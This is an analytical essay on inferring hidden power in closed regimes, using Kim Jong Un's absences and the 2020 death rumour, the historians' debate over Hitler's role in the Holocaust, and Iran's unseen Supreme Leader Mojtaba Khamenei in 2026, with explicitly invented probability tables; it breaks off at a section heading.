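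State media reported no appearance by Kim between 4 September and 14 October 2014. A documentary on 25 September showed him limping and said he had not been feeling well. In early October Hwang visited South Korea with the kind of bodyguards normally reserved for the leader. Jang Jin-sung counted this as further support, according to The Diplomat's *What the Debate Over Who Rules North Korea Really Shows* (2014). Kim missed the party's anniversary on 10 October, and The Washington Times (2014) reported that his absence was adding to speculation that he was no longer in charge. He returned with a walking stick, and South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) said he had had ankle surgery.

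The absence is almost no evidence for or against the theory, since an ankle problem could keep either a dominant ruler or a figurehead out of public view. The silent films were also weak evidence, because Kim Jong Il had been almost silent in public and few outsiders doubted that he ruled.

Korhonen's other signs were more useful because events could contradict them, and did. In March 2018 Kim went to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping. Over the next 15 months he held summits with the presidents of South Korea, the United States and Russia. In Hanoi he bargained with Donald Trump and went home without a deal. Officials who controlled a figurehead could safely send him abroad to shake hands, but they would have taken a large risk by letting him discuss nuclear weapons with only interpreters in the room. Kim also began to set out economic policy in speeches to the party.

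Jang Jin-sung had predicted that Kim could not challenge his father's command while his father's men remained in power. Hwang's loss of the army post by early 2018 is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because the inspection that brought him down reportedly came from the Organisation and Guidance Department itself. In February 2020, however, Kim presided over a Politburo meeting that dismissed Ri Man Gon, whom analysts had identified as the department's director. Arguing that the real power lay with Ri's deputies would be the retreat to an ever more hidden group that Dahl complained about. Nothing since 2014 rules out a milder version of the theory, in which the Kim family's associates rule in alliance with the department and the leader's personal secretariat, as Levi (2019) assumes in *A historical approach to the leadership of the Organisation and Guidance Department*.

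### The death rumour of April 2020

- 12 April: State media report that Kim chaired a Politburo meeting the day before.
- 15 April: He misses the visit to his grandfather's mausoleum on the founder's birthday, for the first time since he took power.
- 20 April: Daily NK, a news site in Seoul, reports that he is recovering from heart surgery. According to NPR's *'No Unusual Signs' That Kim Jong Un's Health Is In Danger*, the story cited several sources until a correction reduced them to one.
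- 21 April, Seoul time: CNN reports American intelligence that Kim may be in "grave danger". Jacobs and Kang (2020), in *Markets drop after reports that North Korean leader Kim Jong Un’s health*, quote unnamed American officials who say he is in critical condition. South Korea's presidential office answers that it sees "no unusual activity" in the North, as DW's *North Korea's Kim reportedly has serious health condition* records.
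- 25 April: The celebrity site TMZ announces that Kim is "reportedly dead", citing media in the region.
- 26 April: Moon Chung-in, an adviser to South Korea's president, says Kim is "alive and well" and has been in the resort town of Wonsan since 13 April. Satellite images show what is probably his train there.
- 28 April: South Korea's unification minister tells parliament that Kim seems to be conducting state business normally.
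- 1 May: Ji Seong-ho, a defector newly elected to South Korea's parliament, is "99 per cent sure" that Kim died the previous weekend, The New Daily (2020) reports.
- 2 May: State media publish pictures of Kim opening a fertiliser factory the day before.

The story seemed more authoritative at each step, although little new evidence emerged. An analyst told BuzzFeed News for *Here’s A Breakdown Of What's Being Reported About Kim Jong Un’s Health* that CNN's vague anonymous sourcing had made the information look more credible than it probably was. Some American officials had their own doubts about Kim's health, so the reports were not purely repetitions of one claim.

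Comparing Kim's 20-day absence in April 2020 with his earlier ones would have calmed people down. The Asan Forum's *Kim Jong-un's Recent Absence* examined his 1,114 public appearances since January 2012 and found that 88.1% came within five days of one another. Only 14 followed a gap of 16 days or more, but 11 of those gaps fell between February 2018 and May 2020, or about one every two and a half months, and two had come earlier in 2020. Kim had returned after all ten earlier gaps in that period. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to such a record, so an analyst using only those ten gaps in April would have put the chance that he would not return at 1 in 12, or about 8%. The only real oddity was the missed anniversary, and nobody outside has established the reason for it. A South Korean official later said there had been no surgery.

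The unification minister was right about Kim, but part of his public argument was weak. He cited letters that state media were publishing in Kim's name, but published correspondence doesn't prove that a leader is alive. On 8 July 1994 the party newspaper printed two foreign leaders' letters to Kim Il Sung, who had died at two that morning. The number of letters a leader sends may be more revealing. Kim Jong Il sent five letters and notes of thanks during his long absence after his stroke in 2008, compared with 11 in the same weeks of 2007 and 16 in 2009. Kim Jong Un sent 12 during his ankle trouble in 2014 and 11 a year earlier. These two cases only suggest that a drop in letters may signal serious illness, and propagandists who notice the pattern could keep the number up.

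### People who came back from the dead

False reports of deaths in Pyongyang go back decades. In November 1986 the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo devoted seven pages to reporting that Kim Il Sung had been assassinated. Hours later, he appeared at an airport to greet a Mongolian delegation. The newspaper apologised 33 years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea’s leaders have vanished from view before — and reappeared* (2020).

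| Person | Report | Where the claim came from | Reappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyon Song Wol, singer | Shot, August 2013 | Chosun Ilbo | State television, May 2014 |
| Kim Kyong Ok, party official | Killed, October 2014 | A group of defectors | Funeral committee list, November 2015 |
| Han Kwang Sang, party finance chief | Executed, May 2015 | NIS | The same list |
| Ri Yong Gil, chief of the general staff | Executed, February 2016 | South Korean intelligence officials | Party congress, May 2016 |
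| Kim Yong Chol, nuclear negotiator | In a labour camp, May 2019 | Chosun Ilbo | A concert, days later |

South Korea's intelligence service did little better than its newspapers. According to the Taipei Times (2014), the NIS director had lent weight to the story about Hyon by saying he was "aware" of the executions. Politics may have played a part in Ri's case. Seoul released word of his death two hours before it announced the closure of the Kaesong factory zone, which it ran jointly with the North. NK News' *False N.Korean official execution report backfires on Seoul* reports that South Korean newspapers questioned the motive. 38 North's *The Gossip Mill* (2016) says that, in general, such stories spread because the two Koreas are still formally at war, South Korean journalists are comfortable with a single anonymous source, and foreign media want page views.

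Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of these errors. The Lowy Institute calls purge stories "generally false" but gives no figures. A fair count would be difficult because an error comes to light only if the regime shows the person again. If a newspaper wrongly reports the execution of a man who has quietly retired, he may never reappear. For the same reason, nobody can check the estimate of about 340 people purged or executed that Reuters (2017) took from a think tank belonging to the NIS. On the other hand, well-known reappearances make people forget the reports that have not been disproved. The NIS said in May 2015 that the regime had executed the defence minister, Hyon Yong Chol, and he has not reappeared.

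### Kim Ju Ae and the next succession

Kim Jong Un's daughter first appeared in state media at a missile launch in November 2022. Outsiders believe she is about 13 and is named Kim Ju Ae, a name they first heard from the American basketball player Dennis Rodman. South Korea's intelligence service, the NIS, called her the likely successor in January 2024. In February 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Güney Kore*, it told lawmakers that she had reached the stage of being designated successor and seemed to be giving opinions on some policies. It also said it would watch whether she attended the party's Ninth Congress, due at the end of that month.

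In April the director of the NIS, Lee Jong-seok, said it was fair to regard Kim Ju Ae as the heir. According to ABC Color's *Seúl afirma que información "fidedigna" apunta a la hija de Kim Jong-un* (2026), he insisted that this judgement came from "credible intelligence" and not just from circumstances, but he did not say what the intelligence was. The public evidence is mostly film of her driving a tank and firing guns. The NIS found that about 60% of her appearances have been military, according to UA.News' *South Korean intelligence sees Kim Ju Ae as likely successor*. By 1 September the NIS was describing her as "in effect" at the stage of internal designation, Segye Ilbo (2026) reports. That is hardly stronger than its wording in February, which suggests that the congress had not settled the matter with a public title.

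Analysts broadly agree that the regime is promoting her, but disagree about why. Mediafax's *Spionajul din Seul* summarises the doubts about her succession, which are that North Korea's very male-dominated society might not accept a woman as leader and that Kim, at 42, could weaken himself by naming an heir so early. Nine days after the September briefing, Associated Press' *South Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026) reported that the NIS was still trying to find out whether Kim has a son.

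The Kim family's past is an awkward baseline for judging whether Kim Jong Un's daughter, Kim Ju Ae, is his heir. State media never showed Kim Jong Un as a child, and he became visible only when he received posts in 2010. Putting a young daughter on television is a departure that could mean she has been designated or simply that the style of propaganda has changed. South Korea's National Intelligence Service correctly told lawmakers in June 2009 that the regime had chosen Kim Jong Un, which counts in its favour. A party post for Kim Ju Ae, or her name on an official list, would be better evidence of succession than another appearance with a tank.

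### Which signs held up

Official lists were the most reliable evidence. Han and Kim Kyong Ok were alive when their names appeared on the funeral committee of November 2015, and Madden argued in The Diplomat's *Funeral List Debunks North Korean Purge Rumors* (2015) that they must also have been on good terms with the leadership. Choe Ryong Hae, who was in trouble at the time, was missing from the same list, but he returned within months and later rose higher than before. An omission is therefore a sign of disfavour rather than death. Lists are much less useful for predicting the future, since Jang Song Thaek was listed fifth a year before his execution.

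Repeated inspections show that the leader is alive and who has access to him. A companion who stops appearing for many months has usually lost at least his job, but Ishiyama's networks showed for 2012 that such evidence is a poor guide to who will lose power permanently. Absences of a few weeks, including Kim's own, were nearly worthless as evidence.

Single anonymous sources did worst, even when they had been right before. The person who told Reuters in 2011 that Kim Jong Un would share power with his uncle and the generals had correctly tipped off the agency about North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. An informant can know the date of a test because officials have already set it, but in December 2011 the men around Kim could not have known how they would divide power because they had not yet fought over it.

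## Hitler's role and what a full archive leaves unsettled

Historians of Nazi Germany, unlike those who study North Korea, have been able to read captured government papers since 1945. They also have the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and the testimony of officials who stood trial. Even so, they argued for decades about how far Adolf Hitler directed his government.

Observers at the time had also misjudged him. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his party had only three seats in the cabinet, including his own, so an analyst who counted ministries would have called him a figurehead. In *Adolf Hitler in der Sicht von Gefolgsleuten und Zeitgenossen* ("Adolf Hitler as His Followers and Contemporaries Saw Him"), the German historian Hans Mommsen recalls the general impression that real power lay with Alfred Hugenberg, the conservative who ran economic policy.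 Hugenberg was out of office by the end of June.

### The two schools

The British historian Tim Mason named the two sides of the later dispute at a conference at Cumberland Lodge, near London, in May 1979 (Bessel 2003, *Functionalists vs. Intentionalists*). Intentionalists explained the regime's actions by Hitler's aims and decisions. Functionalists, also called structuralists, explained them by a system in which competing agencies pushed policy to extremes and Hitler often approved the result.

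Leading intentionalists included Karl Dietrich Bracher, Klaus Hildebrand and Eberhard Jäckel. Jäckel argued that by the mid-1920s Hitler had fixed his two main goals, conquering land in the east and eliminating Europe's Jews, and that he later pursued them with flexible tactics. The best evidence for this is that the regime's actions after 1939 closely matched what Hitler had written in *Mein Kampf*. He could also do what he liked. Kershaw (1993) argues in *Working Towards the Führer* that it is hard to see who could have restrained him after February 1938, when he got rid of the war minister and the head of the army. In *Was Hitler a Weak Dictator?*, Williamson quotes Norman Rich's summary of this view, that "Hitler was master in the Third Reich".

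The match between Hitler's book and his later actions is weaker evidence than it looks, because a goal from the 1920s doesn't show who made a particular decision in 1941. Mommsen complained that Hitler left few revealing statements of policy from his years in power, and that the intentionalists had turned this lack to their advantage by treating his programme as already complete.

The functionalists, led by Mommsen and Martin Broszat, relied heavily on evidence about Hitler's working habits. His former adjutant Fritz Wiedemann said that Hitler disliked reading documents, usually appeared shortly before lunch, and settled important matters without asking for the files. Hans Lammers, the official who linked Hitler to the ministries, wrote on 21 October 1938 to beg for an audience. He had last been able to report in detail on 4 September. The cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938, and Hitler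 kept creating special agencies that answered only to him and whose powers overlapped with the ministries'.

Mommsen thought that this disorder produced a "cumulative radicalisation", in which agencies competed by proposing ever harsher measures and nobody could make them compromise. The pogrom of November 1938, known as Kristallnacht, is a good example. Goebbels instigated it with Hitler's approval, but Reinhard Heydrich of the SS, the party's elite police and security organisation, ended up in charge of coordinating policy towards the Jews.

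Mommsen famously called Hitler "in many ways a weak dictator". He denied that Hitler used his position to steer the regime, but he didn't mean that others could overrule him. He wrote that Hitler kept an unchallenged veto until the end of the regime and was indispensable in holding it together. By Dahl's measure, a man who wins every conflict he enters is powerful even if he enters few, so the two schools disagreed partly about the meaning of "weak".

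They also argued about morality. In 1976 Bracher accused his opponents of trivialising Nazism by avoiding the question of guilt. Mason replied that the intentionalists condemned the regime without explaining it. Bessel thinks the conference was really about this moral dispute, and it helps to explain why the argument became so bitter. But Hitler's guilt doesn't depend on whether he thought of a crime himself or approved somebody else's proposal.

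### The decision to murder Europe's Jews

No written order by Hitler to exterminate the Jews has been found, but this is only weak evidence that he never gave one. Kershaw counts only one major policy document that Hitler composed himself between 1933 and 1945, a memorandum on the economy. Hitler authorised the murder of mentally ill and disabled Germans in writing, but with a few lines on his private notepaper. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, vowed that the murder of the Jews would never be documented. According to Brayard's *To Be Exterminated as Partisans* (2008), Himmler had Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, destroy his office's files.

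Suppose there was a 95% chance that no written order would survive if Hitler had given a clear spoken one, and a 99% chance if he hadn't (these figures are invented). If we initially thought there was a 50% chance that he gave such a spoken order, finding no written order would lower that only to 49%.

The killing began with the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. SS and police units first shot Jewish officials and Communist Party members, then all Jewish men of military age, and from August women and children. By the end of the summer they were wiping out whole communities. At Babi Yar, outside Kyiv, they shot 33,000 people in two days. In the autumn local SS and party leaders in occupied Poland began preparing to use gas, and killing in gas vans began at Chelmno in December.

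Broszat argued in 1977 that there may never have been a single decision to exterminate the Jews. Hitler was demanding a Europe without Jews, but the German advance had stalled, so there were no trains to move them and nowhere to send them. Local officials began killing the people they could not house, and the killings grew into a programme. Broszat pointed out that Goebbels wrote about deportation in his diary in late 1941 but never mentioned a plan for extermination. In September Himmler had announced that 60,000 German Jews would spend the winter in the ghetto at Lodz, and he then quarrelled with a local official over whether they would fit. Broszat thought the quarrel made no sense if the SS already planned to kill them.

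In *A Reply to Martin Broszat Regarding the Origins of the Final Solution*, Browning answered that Goebbels, the propaganda minister, was poorly informed. In March 1942 he was still writing that the Jews might be sent to Madagascar, a plan that even junior Foreign Office staff knew had been abandoned. The Lodz transports were improvised, but that may have been because Hitler suddenly wanted German Jews deported before a larger plan was ready. In October 1941 an official recorded that a member of Hitler's Chancellery was prepared to help build gassing equipment in Riga, and that Eichmann agreed.

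Browning concluded that Hitler solicited a plan for extermination in the summer of 1941 and approved it in October or November. He relied partly on Eichmann and on Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, who both said after the war that they had heard of an order from Hitler in the summer. Their testimony needs caution because both had an interest in blaming an order from above, Höss at first mixed up events of 1941 and 1942, and Eichmann changed his account of when he first visited Auschwitz. Browning also allowed that there may have been no explicit order, since Himmler and Heydrich needed "little more than a nod".

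### Himmler's note of 18 December 1941

After the Soviet collapse, historians found Himmler's appointment book in Moscow, among papers the Red Army had seized. Himmler had listed "Jewish question" as a topic for a meeting with Hitler on 18 December 1941. He wrote "to be exterminated as partisans" beside it in slightly smaller letters, probably during the meeting.

In *The Wannsee Conference, the Fate of German Jews, and Hitler's Decision*, Gerlach (1998) used the note to argue that Hitler decided in December 1941 to murder all of Europe's Jews. In January 1939 Hitler had publicly threatened that a new world war would end in their destruction. On 12 December 1941, the day after Germany declared war on the United States, he reminded party leaders of this threat, and Goebbels wrote in his diary, "Now the world war has come." Four days later Hans Frank, who governed much of occupied Poland, told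 his officials that Berlin had answered "Liquidate them yourselves!" to his requests to send Jews farther east.

By then, the Germans had already murdered more than half a million Soviet Jews and were building a death camp at Belzec, which is a difficulty for Gerlach. Other historians read the same four words differently.

| Historian | When Hitler decided | Meaning of Himmler's note |
|---|---|---|
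| Broszat | Perhaps never in one decision; the programme grew until spring 1942 | He wrote before the note was found |
| Browning | Summer 1941, with a plan approved that autumn | Probably how to justify and talk about the killing |
| Gerlach | December 1941 | An order |
| Peter Longerich | In stages until spring 1942 | Confirmation that the murder of Soviet Jews should continue |

Brayard thinks Himmler may have been getting approval for steps that he and Heydrich had taken since the speech of 12 December. Brayard doubts that the note was an order for immediate, total killing, because the massacres in Soviet territory slackened that winter and Himmler was still telling Frank in March 1942 that he wanted a little more than half of the Jews in Frank's territory killed that year.

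The note can't settle the matter, because Himmler could easily have written those words under any of these accounts. Most historians choose the reading that fits the date they already favour. Rush had the same problem interpreting capital letters in *Pravda*, even though Himmler's note is a private record by someone who was in the room with Hitler.

The date of Hitler's decision affects the explanation of his motives. He was confident of victory if he decided in the summer or early autumn of 1941, but by December he was facing a world war and may have seen the Jews as an enemy behind the lines. The date has much less bearing on who held power. Even Broszat thought it inconceivable that the killing went ahead without Hitler's knowledge and approval. He wrote his article to refute the claim that the genocide happened behind Hitler's back, made by David Irving, whom a British court later found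 to be a Holocaust denier.

### Two conflicts that Hitler won

In August 1941 Heydrich and Goebbels pressed Hitler to deport the German Jews at once, and he refused. In mid-September Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied east, urged him to deport them in retaliation for Stalin's deportation of the Volga Germans, and Hitler agreed. Within days Himmler was arranging the transports, which began in October despite the objections from Lodz. Powerful men had wanted the deportations for weeks but couldn't start them without Hitler's approval. But the proposal came from his subordinates, as the functionalists would expect.

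On 22 September 1942 Himmler went to see Hitler with another vague item on his list: "Jewish emigration: what are the next steps?" By then "emigration" meant murder. He took no notes this time, but Brayard reconstructs the meeting from orders that followed. Himmler had wanted to keep some Jewish workers alive in a few production areas in Poland and to build factories in concentration camps inside Germany. Hitler rejected both plans, and the SS was soon moving Jewish prisoners out of the camps in Germany to Auschwitz and Majdanek.

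The next day Hitler reprimanded his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who had halted talks with Germany's allies about deporting their Jews. Ribbentrop then told his diplomats to speed the talks up. Within about two days, Hitler had overruled Himmler, the head of the SS, about his factories and changed Ribbentrop's course, so he was not merely signing what his subordinates gave him.

### Working towards the Führer

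In February 1934 Werner Willikens, a senior official in Prussia's agriculture ministry, gave a routine speech to farm officials from all over Germany. He said that the Führer (leader) could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve, so everyone had a duty to "work towards" him along the lines he would wish. *Hopping in His Matchbox*, in the London Review of Books, notes that the German phrase is hard to translate precisely.

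Kershaw made this phrase the centre of his explanation of how the regime could become steadily more extreme without a steady flow of orders. The process worked roughly like this:

1. Hitler announced a broad aim, such as making a conquered province German, and left the method open.
2. Officials guessed what would please him and competed to deliver it.
3. Hitler avoided taking sides until someone was winning, which also protected his reputation if a scheme failed.
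4. He approved the result and often gave the winner more power, so others learned to go further next time.

Hitler told his party bosses in the annexed parts of Poland that in ten years he wanted to hear only that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to do it first. Greiser recommended killing 100,000 Jews in his province. In May 1942 he proposed killing 35,000 Poles with incurable tuberculosis. Other officials feared that the secret would get out and wanted to consult Hitler. Greiser saw no need, because Hitler had already told him to deal with the Jews according to his own judgement.

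Greiser acted without a specific order, but his freedom to do so came from Hitler. Kershaw argues that Hitler was indispensable because he was the only link between the rival parts of the regime, and because officials could justify almost anything in his name. Stalin dominated his regime too, but he chaired committees and sent out a stream of letters and directives, so he left far more paper than Hitler did.

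### Objections to Kershaw's account

In the same speech, Willikens complained that many officials had waited for instructions and would probably continue to do so. He was urging them to anticipate Hitler because they often didn't, so Kershaw has to base his case on what people such as Greiser did.

The idea can also be stretched too far. Kershaw applies it to businessmen who questioned a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry and to people who denounced their neighbours to the secret police to settle a grudge. They may have helped the regime, but they could have behaved much the same under any government that rewarded informers. If every act that helps a ruler counts as working towards him, no evidence could contradict the theory. The theory is more informative when limited to people who would have acted differently if they had thought the ruler wanted something else.

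Brayard objects that Hitler did more than approve proposals, and the meeting of September 1942 supports him. Kershaw accepts part of this, citing Dieter Rebentisch's 1989 study of the wartime administration, which found that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs far more than historians had thought. But he usually intervened because a favourite who had given him one-sided information prompted him to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the favourite then had some of the real authority. Hitler intervened directly in military matters at daily conferences from the middle of the war.

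Bessel judges that most serious historians of the regime are now partly intentionalists and partly functionalists. Kershaw's later article, *Hitler's Role in the "Final Solution"*, describes pressure from the centre and activism lower down as reinforcing each other. *The Role of Hitler in the "Final Solution"*, a review of Kershaw's biography of Hitler, says the idea of "working towards the Führer" offers a way out of a sterile debate. Historians agree less about the date of the decision. Brayard writes that most now place it at the end of 1941, probably in December, but Longerich's account of a gradual escalation into 1942 conflicts with this.

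### Telling a dominant ruler from a weak one

Much of the evidence in the debate was of a kind that either sort of ruler could produce.

| Evidence | Dominant ruler | Weak ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Few written orders | Fits, if officials know his wishes or he gives orders orally | Fits, if he isn't deciding |
| Ministers wait weeks to see him | Fits, if he can afford to ignore them | Fits, if he neglects the work |
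| Agencies with overlapping powers | Fits, if rivals need him to settle their disputes | Fits, if he can't impose order |
| Officials start policies themselves | Fits, if they are anticipating him | Fits, if they are ignoring him |
| Deportations from Germany wait for his consent | Fits | Counts against |
| Himmler loses the argument over Jewish workers | Fits | Counts against |

The first four rows show why more documents didn't end the dispute. Historians could keep finding chaotic offices and neglected files, but both sides could explain them. The last two rows are cases of conflict, which historians could use only because the archives showed what Himmler, Heydrich and Goebbels had wanted beforehand.

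When Hitler changed a policy, officials did not always follow fully. In August 1941, after protests from churchmen, he ordered an end to the gassing of disabled patients in Germany. Staff at the gassing centres obeyed, but doctors in many asylums went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation. It is unclear whether Hitler, who had authorised the killing in the first place, wanted it to continue.

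An archive can't show what would have happened without Hitler. On 8 November 1939 Georg Elser, a carpenter, set off a bomb in a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes after Hitler had left. If it had killed him, his designated successor would have been Hermann Göring, who in July 1941 signed the instruction to Heydrich to prepare a "total solution" of the Jewish question. The SS and the party bosses in Poland would also have remained. A strict functionalist might expect them to have become more murderous anyway. Kershaw doubts that any other Nazi leader could have taken Hitler's place, which suggests that rivalry among the leaders might instead have broken up the regime.

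## Iran since March 2026 and its unseen Supreme Leader

American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, on 28 February 2026, the first day of a war. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the leader, named his son Mojtaba to succeed him. By early December Mojtaba Khamenei had made no verified public appearance, and outsiders disagreed about whether he was making any decisions.

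Formally, the Supreme Leader commands the armed forces and has the final say on major policy. The elected president, Masoud Pezeshkian, runs the government and chairs the Supreme National Security Council, but under Article 176 of the constitution the council's decisions take effect only when the leader confirms them. Article 111 lets the Assembly of Experts declare a leader incapable and provides for a temporary council to replace him. Outlook India points out that the authorities have not announced any such step. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, or the Guard, is a separate military force with a large political and economic role.

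### What outsiders have seen and heard

- 12 March: A television presenter reads out Khamenei's first message, according to NDTV's *Mojataba Khamenei's Cardboard Cutout Video Viral Amid His Public Absence*.
- 4 June: A cleric reads his message at a memorial for Ruhollah Khomeini, the republic's founder. His father regularly attended such events.
- 5 July: He misses the funeral prayers for his father.
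- 8 August: The Mehr news agency posts a 12-second clip as the first video of the new leader. Viewers soon recognise it as old footage, apparently of a religious class, the Russian-language site IsraelInfo reports.
- Late August: The Fars news agency releases an undated clip in which he speaks. Hindustan Times' *Mojtaba Khamenei's voice finally heard* could not verify it.
- 31 October: His website reports that he has met senior commanders.
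- 26 November: In a written message, he tells the Basij, the Guard's volunteer militia, to expand its reach.

The Greek site Newsbomb counted 21 statements from the Supreme Leader in his first six months. Iranian officials admit he was hurt in the war but call the injuries minor. According to Western reports summarised by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he lost a leg and his face is badly disfigured. No independent doctor has reported on his condition.

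### Who is said to be deciding

Iranian officials say that Khamenei makes decisions from hiding. American officials partly supported this account in June. In *Iran's invisible leader*, Stephen N R quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that Khamenei was "increasingly engaging at some level" and President Trump as saying that he was "involved, absolutely". Both men had access to intelligence, but they were also negotiating with Iran, and a deal looks more solid if the man who must approve it is taking part. Rubio added that everything from Khamenei had come in writing or through intermediaries. Farzan Sabet, an Iran expert in Geneva, thought Khamenei probably helped set the broad direction, including the terms for talks, but was less involved than his father had been.

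The Economist reported on 15 November that six men on the Supreme National Security Council were making the key decisions. Charter 97's *The Economist рассказал, кто и как фактически управляет Ираном* (2026), a summary on a Belarusian news site, lists them as Pezeshkian, the Guard's commander Ahmad Vahidi, the council's secretary Mohsen Rezaei, the parliamentary speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the chief of the general staff Ali Abdollahi and the foreign minister Abbas Araghchi. The Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda ran the same list, also summarising The Economist, so the two articles count as one source.

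Others say the Guard rules. In March the political scientist Saeid Golkar argued in Persuasion that its commanders were probably already making the most important decisions, and that Khamenei was a figurehead if he was incapacitated. ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* cites a Reuters report of 28 April that also described the commanders as dominant. In August former Iranian and Israeli intelligence officials told Perry that the Guard might now dominate key decisions (*Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, 2026).

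The remaining view is that no single person or body is in control. Thomas Juneau of the University of Ottawa says Khamenei lacks his father's ability to balance competing centres of power. *Who is in charge of Iran?* (Goat, 2026) quotes a Vox article that found "something of a power vacuum" in Tehran.

These accounts overlap because at least three of The Economist's six men have served in the Guard. Rule by the council and rule by the Guard would therefore look much the same unless Pezeshkian or Araghchi won an argument with the commanders.

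### His absence from the funeral

Ali Khamenei's funeral lasted six days, and most of Iran's elite attended, including another of his sons. Mojtaba's absence tells us very little about who rules, even though it seemed extraordinary. South China Morning Post's *Mojtaba Khamenei’s absence signals shifting role for Iran leader* (2026) offered two explanations, that he was too badly injured to attend or that Israel or the United States might target him. The danger of an attack is enough to explain his absence, since the two countries had just killed his father. A dominant ruler would stay away to save his life, and people ruling through a figurehead would also keep him away, because they need him alive to keep using his name.

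The lack of a fresh recording is a little more informative. Ali Khamenei also went into hiding during the war of June 2025, but he recorded televised addresses and reappeared after about three weeks. Mojtaba's written messages evidently get out safely, so a dated recording presumably could too. However, Iranian sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Okaz, that his advisers had warned him against releasing even audio in case somebody traced it. A facial injury would also explain the silence without implying that he had lost power.

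Several people close to the family say that Mojtaba Khamenei attended the burial in secret. *Where is Mojtaba?* (Azarmehr, 2026) recounts one version, in which a religious singer heard from the shrine's custodian that Khamenei had come at midnight and stayed until seven. No named witness has confirmed it. Another cleric said that footage existed but that the Supreme National Security Council had forbidden its release. If so, the council would control what the public sees of its own superior, but the claim is secondhand.

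### The meeting with the commanders

The report of 31 October, published on Khamenei's own website, named Vahidi as the Guard's commander and attributed military directives to Khamenei. A leader in charge would hold such meetings and announce them. But anyone ruling in his name would also want soldiers to believe that their orders came from him, so the report hardly helps to show who is in charge.

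Pezeshkian's accounts of his own access are better evidence because they have been awkward for the regime. On 21 July he said that contact with Khamenei was increasing by the day. In early August he called communication "very difficult at the moment". Days later, state media announced that the two had met in late July. In September he told CBS News that he had met Khamenei twice, once for more than seven hours, and that the leader was completely healthy. He had no obvious reason to invent difficulty in communicating, but any Iranian president would have to say that the leader was well. If they really met only twice in six months, Khamenei can't have been supervising the government closely, though the commanders may have seen him more often.

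### The order to negotiate

On 9 November Pezeshkian said that Khamenei had told officials to end the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States and seek a negotiated settlement. This may be true, but Pezeshkian also had good reason to attribute a conciliatory policy to someone hardliners could not criticise. They had attacked him in March for apologising to Gulf countries that Iran had struck, and he had partly backed down. If he made the order up, Khamenei's office or the Guard could contradict him, so each week without a denial makes it more likely that somebody powerful had approved the statement.

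The order is also hard to reconcile with what people in Tehran were saying three months earlier. Iran and the United States had agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June that collapsed in July. Sharifi and Pourostad (2026) report in *Iran's Security Reshuffle Exposes Rift Dating Back To Cease-Fire Deal* that Iran's factions read an August appointment as proof that Khamenei had never fully supported the memorandum. He may have changed his mind, or each side may have been attributing its own preference to a man nobody could question.

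The talks do count against the strongest version of the claim that the Guard rules Iran. Golkar wrote in March that a hidden command run by the Guard would be far less likely to compromise or test a diplomatic opening. The ceasefire came the next month. Either the Guard was not in full control, or its commanders were more willing to bargain than he thought.

### Rezaei's appointments

On 9 August Khamenei made Rezaei his representative on the Supreme National Security Council, and Pezeshkian made him its secretary. Rezaei had commanded the Guard from 1981 to 1997 and later failed four times to win the presidency. Al Bawaba's *Iran's Power Shake-Up* (2026) describes hours of contradictory Iranian reports about which job he was getting. Khamenei could have chosen him, or the commanders could have agreed on him and had Khamenei and Pezeshkian sign. The choice of Rezaei does little to show which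 happened, because his predecessor, Mohammad Baqer Zolqadr, was also a Guard veteran.

In November Rezaei filled the council's secretariat with people responsible for the economy, energy, infrastructure and food. Sputnik Türkiye's *İran'ın güvenlik yönetiminde kritik atama* (2026) reports that at the end of the month he also appointed a deputy for defence, Yahya Rahim Safavi, who had succeeded him as the Guard's commander in 1997. Ministers already cover most of these subjects, but Rezaei's appointees, unlike ministers, don't need parliament's approval. One Iranian site called them his "personal cabinet". Gulf News' *Iran’s quiet power shift* found no public evidence that Pezeshkian had objected, and one appointee had worked in his interior ministry. Rezaei is clearly gaining influence, but nobody has yet visibly lost a dispute with him.

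Rezaei could be gaining real authority even if Khamenei is alive, lucid and reading every paper. Khamenei reportedly communicates through a slow chain of intermediaries, and Rezaei carried his message to President Putin. Hiding cuts Khamenei off from information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this would shift real authority to Rezaei, much as an illness would.

NDTV's Hindi site took the appointments as a sign that Khamenei was tightening his grip on power. It also cited his call to reorganise the Basij and a bill, drafted on his orders, to overhaul the intelligence ministry. At least six senior clerics had also recently recognised him as a religious authority whom Shia Muslims should follow. Golkar told the site that the two reforms would help Khamenei and the political elite consolidate power, which gives Khamenei more of a role than Golkar's March article did. But if others are ruling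 through Khamenei, they would also benefit from his name carrying more weight.

### What the four signs add up to

The table gives invented chances of seeing each sign under each account.

| Sign | Khamenei decides | Council decides | Guard decides | Nobody in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the funeral | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Website reports a meeting with commanders | 90% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
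| President announces an order to negotiate | 30% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Rezaei gets the post and builds a large staff | 20% | 25% | 25% | 10% |

An observer who started with 25% for each account and treated the signs as independent would end with 34% for Khamenei, 43% for the council, 14% for the Guard and 9% for nobody. The funeral barely affects these figures because its likelihood ratios are all close to 1. Most of the case against the Guard comes from the 10% in the third row. If that figure were 20%, the Guard's share would rise from 14% to 25%. Nine months of news have therefore done little to show whether Khamenei rules from hiding or a council governs in his name. Some form of shared rule, in which Khamenei approves or occasionally blocks what others propose, seems most plausible, but the evidence for it is weak.

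### Written messages and artificial images

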